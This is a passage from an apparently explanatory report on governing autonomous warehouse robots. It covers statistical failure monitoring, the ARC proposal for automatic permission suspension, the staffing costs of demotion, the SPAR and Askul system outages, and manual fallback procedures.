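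The cumulative-sum chart detects the drift three days sooner than the daily alarm set at seven failures, preventing nearly 300 failed picks, and raises about half as many false alarms. A daily limit of six would detect the drift even sooner, but would raise a false alarm every two months. If the failure rate jumps to 5%, the daily alarms are slightly faster. This fits the general advice in *Exponentially weighted moving average—Moving average charts for monitoring the process mean* to use fixed-limit charts for large shifts and cumulative sums for small and moderate ones.

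The gap in detection time can be wider. In simulations for *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative*, a fixed-limit chart took an average of 23.0 quarters to detect a change in doctors' behaviour, while a cumulative-sum chart took 6.7. A warehouse's gain will depend on its failure rates, sample sizes and alarm limits.

An alarm doesn't identify what changed. According to *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine*, a standard cumulative-sum chart can respond to a different mix of patients even when the surgery is as good as before. Similarly, if a robot fails on 0.8% of boxes and 5% of pouches, its overall failure rate doubles from 1% to 2% when pouches grow from 5% to 29% of its work. Nothing is wrong with the gripper, but the extra failures are real, and the company may still want people to pick the pouches.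 Comparing each day's failures with the number expected for that day's products would distinguish a change in products from a decline in the robot's performance.

With 20 cells, each using its own chart, the site would have a false alarm about every 22 days. Demoting a cell after every alarm would be wasteful. The worker could instead check 1,000 more recordings of the cell, which takes under an hour and a half, and demote it if more than 15 show a failure. A cell with a failure rate still at 1% would pass this check about 95% of the time, and one at 2% would pass only about 15% of the time. The delay is acceptable because these failures cost a few euros each.

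### The ARC proposal

In September 2026, *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposed a system in which permission ends automatically. The system, Autonomous Robotics Compliance, comes from Wybe Labs, a company that develops governance tools for autonomous systems. It combines a safety test of the AI model, an independent assessment of the whole robot, and a permission to work.

Each permission covers one robot, one type of task and one site, at an autonomy level from A0, where a person operates the robot remotely, to A5, "open autonomy". A5 cannot be approved, because Eide and Holt consider the evidence too weak to support operation without any supervision or limits. A permission starts as provisional and becomes earned after enough supervised work. If the robot later fails to meet the conditions, its permission is automatically suspended and drops one level. A minor injury or a near miss also suspends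 it, and an injury that needs treatment revokes it.

The way a robot learns also limits its level. A robot whose model is frozen, or changes only through tested updates, can reach A4. One that learns on site can reach A3, and one that learns from a whole fleet is normally held to A2. These limits are sensible because trial results may no longer apply to a robot that changes every night.

The proposed thresholds are less convincing. For an A3 robot that works near people in an institution such as a care home, Eide and Holt suggest at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. Over exactly 400 hours, that allows one intervention. A robot whose true intervention rate is twice the limit would still pass about 41% of the time. The limit also can't be applied directly to warehouses. At the intervention rate Körber claims for its picking arms, an arm making 600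 picks an hour would need help 150 to 200 times per 100 hours, though most of that help would be harmless guidance on where to grip.

ARC is a proposal, not a standard or a legal requirement, and it appeared as a preprint without peer review. Eide and Holt report no field trial and say they have not validated the thresholds. Their worked example, a robot that delivers meals in a care home, uses illustrative scores. A November follow-up, *CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026), sets out what a robot would need to show before it helped a patient into a wheelchair, but it states that "No robot is evaluated here." It first presents a figure for agreement between evaluators as a supposition and later attributes it to a pilot study, so it is unclear whether the figure was measured. The paper on continuous monitoring, the part most relevant to losing permission, was still in preparation. Wybe Labs declares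 a commercial interest.

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) proposes a similar rule for AI agents in finance. An agent needs formal approval to gain authority, but a violation or a drift in behaviour triggers a review, a downgrade or a suspension. This asymmetry makes sense where wrongly keeping a permission can do more harm than wrongly withdrawing it, though in a warehouse withdrawing it can also do a lot of harm.

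### When demotion overloads the staff

The case for automatic demotion is strongest when the warehouse is busiest. A manager with 5,000 late orders has a strong incentive to believe that a rise in failures is temporary, but a rule can be set in a quiet month, before that pressure arises. The rule also works at three in the morning, when the person with authority to demote the system may be asleep.

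The objection is that the work still has to be done when the system loses permission. Suppose a faulty update causes all 20 cells to fail their checks, and the rule moves them from independent mode to one where a person must approve every pick. At 600 picks an hour each, the cells would generate 12,000 requests an hour. A person who spends five seconds on each request can answer 720 an hour, so the site would need 17 people doing nothing else. A single supervisor would either let the queue grow or approve picks without looking, in which case the cells would in effect still be acting alone.

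A partial shutdown may also be harder to manage than a complete one. In FreightWaves' *Warehouses face $100K-hour downtime risk as cloud outages mount*, Brian Kirst of Synergy Logistics said that outages affecting only some of the automation were often more damaging because they created doubt about the whole operation. Synergy benefits from this argument because it sells software meant to keep warehouses running through such outages, but the difficulty is plausible, since staff would have to know which cells can pick alone and which need approval.

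These are good reasons to plan for demotion, but they don't justify leaving an unreliable system in charge. The company can install each update on two cells and wait a week before updating the rest. If the update fails during that week, people have to take over 1,200 picks an hour instead of 12,000. The company can also demote the arm only for pouches and let it keep picking boxes on its own. It can choose a fallback that the available staff can handle, for example by stopping half the cells and sending their orders to manual stations.

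How quickly a system loses permission should depend on the danger. A truck that has failed to detect a person should stop at once, however many orders that delays. An arm whose failure rate has risen to 2% can keep working alone until the next shift arrives with extra pickers. ARC lowers a system by one level for every lapse, which is probably too uniform. One level may be too little for a model that confuses two medicines and unnecessary for an arm that needs a new suction cup. Automatic suspension after a near miss also gives busy workers a reason not to report one, so the company should have enough spare staff to cover the suspended system's work.

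### What a failed launch cost SPAR

Changing a warehouse's systems can be expensive if the warehouse can't recover quickly when the change fails, as happened at SPAR Group, a South African company that supplies independently owned grocery shops. The failure involved ordinary business software, not AI, but the warehouse still had to keep shops stocked while the system directing its work was unreliable.

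SPAR was replacing its company-wide business software and warehouse management system with products from SAP, a German software company. Work began at its distribution centre in KwaZulu-Natal in October 2022 (McLeod, 2023), and the new system went live there in February 2023. According to ITWeb Africa's *Spar Group loses $43m due to software glitches*, this was the first regional centre to switch, which SPAR said limited the risk to the others. Food Business MEA's *SPAR warns of up to 60% earnings drop after SAP system disruption* lists data transfer errors, broken workflows, trouble connecting to older systems and limited warehouse functions. Shops ran short of stock and deliveries came late.

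SPAR supplied the shops from three other distribution centres and had suppliers send more goods directly. McLeod reports that the KwaZulu-Natal centre was serving all its shops again from August 2023, about six months after the launch.

By the end of March, SPAR had lost an estimated R786 million ($43 million) in wholesale turnover. SPAR Group's *Trading Statement for the Year Ended 30 September 2023* (2023) put the full-year loss at R1.6 billion in turnover and R720 million in profit. It also reported a further R94 million write-off because the company had changed its plans for the software abroad. If the two turnover figures are comparable, about half the year's lost turnover came before April.

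Most of the lost profit probably came from extra costs and poorer margins on the goods SPAR sold, rather than from lost sales. SPAR Group (2024) reported a gross margin of 9.6% in southern Africa, and at that rate R1.6 billion of sales would have brought in only about R154 million in gross profit. In June 2024, buyers still had too little information about prices and subsidies and the warehouse system was still inefficient, and SPAR had decided to replace it. In 2026 one of SPAR's largest franchisees sued for R168.7 million over the rollout, according to ITWeb.

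These figures don't separate the cost of bad software from the cost of having no quick way to return to the old system. Starting with one centre clearly helped, because the others could still send goods. A tested way to return might have helped more. Raconteur makes this point about warehouse software generally. It reports that the clothing retailer Asos lost £25 million in 2019 after new picking algorithms went wrong and it had to cancel incomplete orders.

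Askul, a Japanese supplier of office goods, had to fall back much further. Ransomware, which locks a company's data until the company pays, hit its systems on 19 October 2025. The attackers also deleted backups, and Security Affairs' *Askul data breach exposed over 700,000 records after ransomware attack* quotes the chief executive saying that disruption to "our highly automated logistics systems" had halted services. Askul took fax orders for a limited range of products, then resumed some online sales to businesses after about six weeks, according to The Record's *Japan’s Askul resumes limited online sales 6 weeks after ransomware attack*. Jiji Press' *Askul Resumes System-Based Shipments after Cyberattack* (2025) reports that system-based shipping restarted at two centres on 17 December, with eight still to follow. Japan IR's *Notice Regarding Recording of Special Loss Due to System Failure*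 (2026) reports a special loss of 5.216 billion yen, or about $34 million.

### What people need to take over

Askul's fax orders suggest that people may be able to do only a little of an automated warehouse's work by hand. If 20 cells make 12,000 picks an hour and a person at a manual station makes 200, replacing all the cells takes 60 trained pickers. A site with 15 can do a quarter of the work. It has to decide beforehand which orders to pick first, perhaps medicines and orders already promised for that day, and the online shop has to stop accepting orders that nobody can pick. The 15 must also be on shift, because a list of people who once took a course doesn't show who is available at night.

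The procedure should fit on a few printed pages and cover who declares the change, where the paper pick lists are, who may enter the robot area once the power is off, and how packers get address labels if the usual printer depends on the network. Goods stored deep in a robotic grid may be impossible to reach by hand, so the company might keep some stock of its most urgent products on ordinary shelves.

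Pickers also need to know where everything is. The software can save a list of locations every 15 minutes to a computer that works without the network. At 12,000 picks an hour, that list may be 3,000 picks out of date. Staff have to write down everything they take, and someone has to enter it into the software before the robots restart. Otherwise the software will send robot arms to bins that people have emptied.

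A system that loses permission partway through a task should leave the task in a safe state. Eide and Holt propose that robots secure any held object, announce the problem, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait, in that order. A forklift with a raised pallet might first have to lower it. Software tasks can be left half done too. If an agent has reserved six cartons but hasn't yet sent anyone to fetch them, the record shows six fewer cartons than are available to pickers. The company should cancel or reassign every open task at the handover, or the system may resume after the repair and ship an order that somebody has already packed by hand.

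The monthly hour of manual work that helps people keep their skills can also serve as a rehearsal. The site could switch two cells to manual work without warning the shift and time how long the first hand-picked order takes to leave. Staff should also check 100 locations against the saved list and count the open tasks nobody has claimed. The exercise has to include the return to automation, when staff enter the paper records and check the stock, because the cells shouldn't pick alone again until the software has a record of what people did while it was off.
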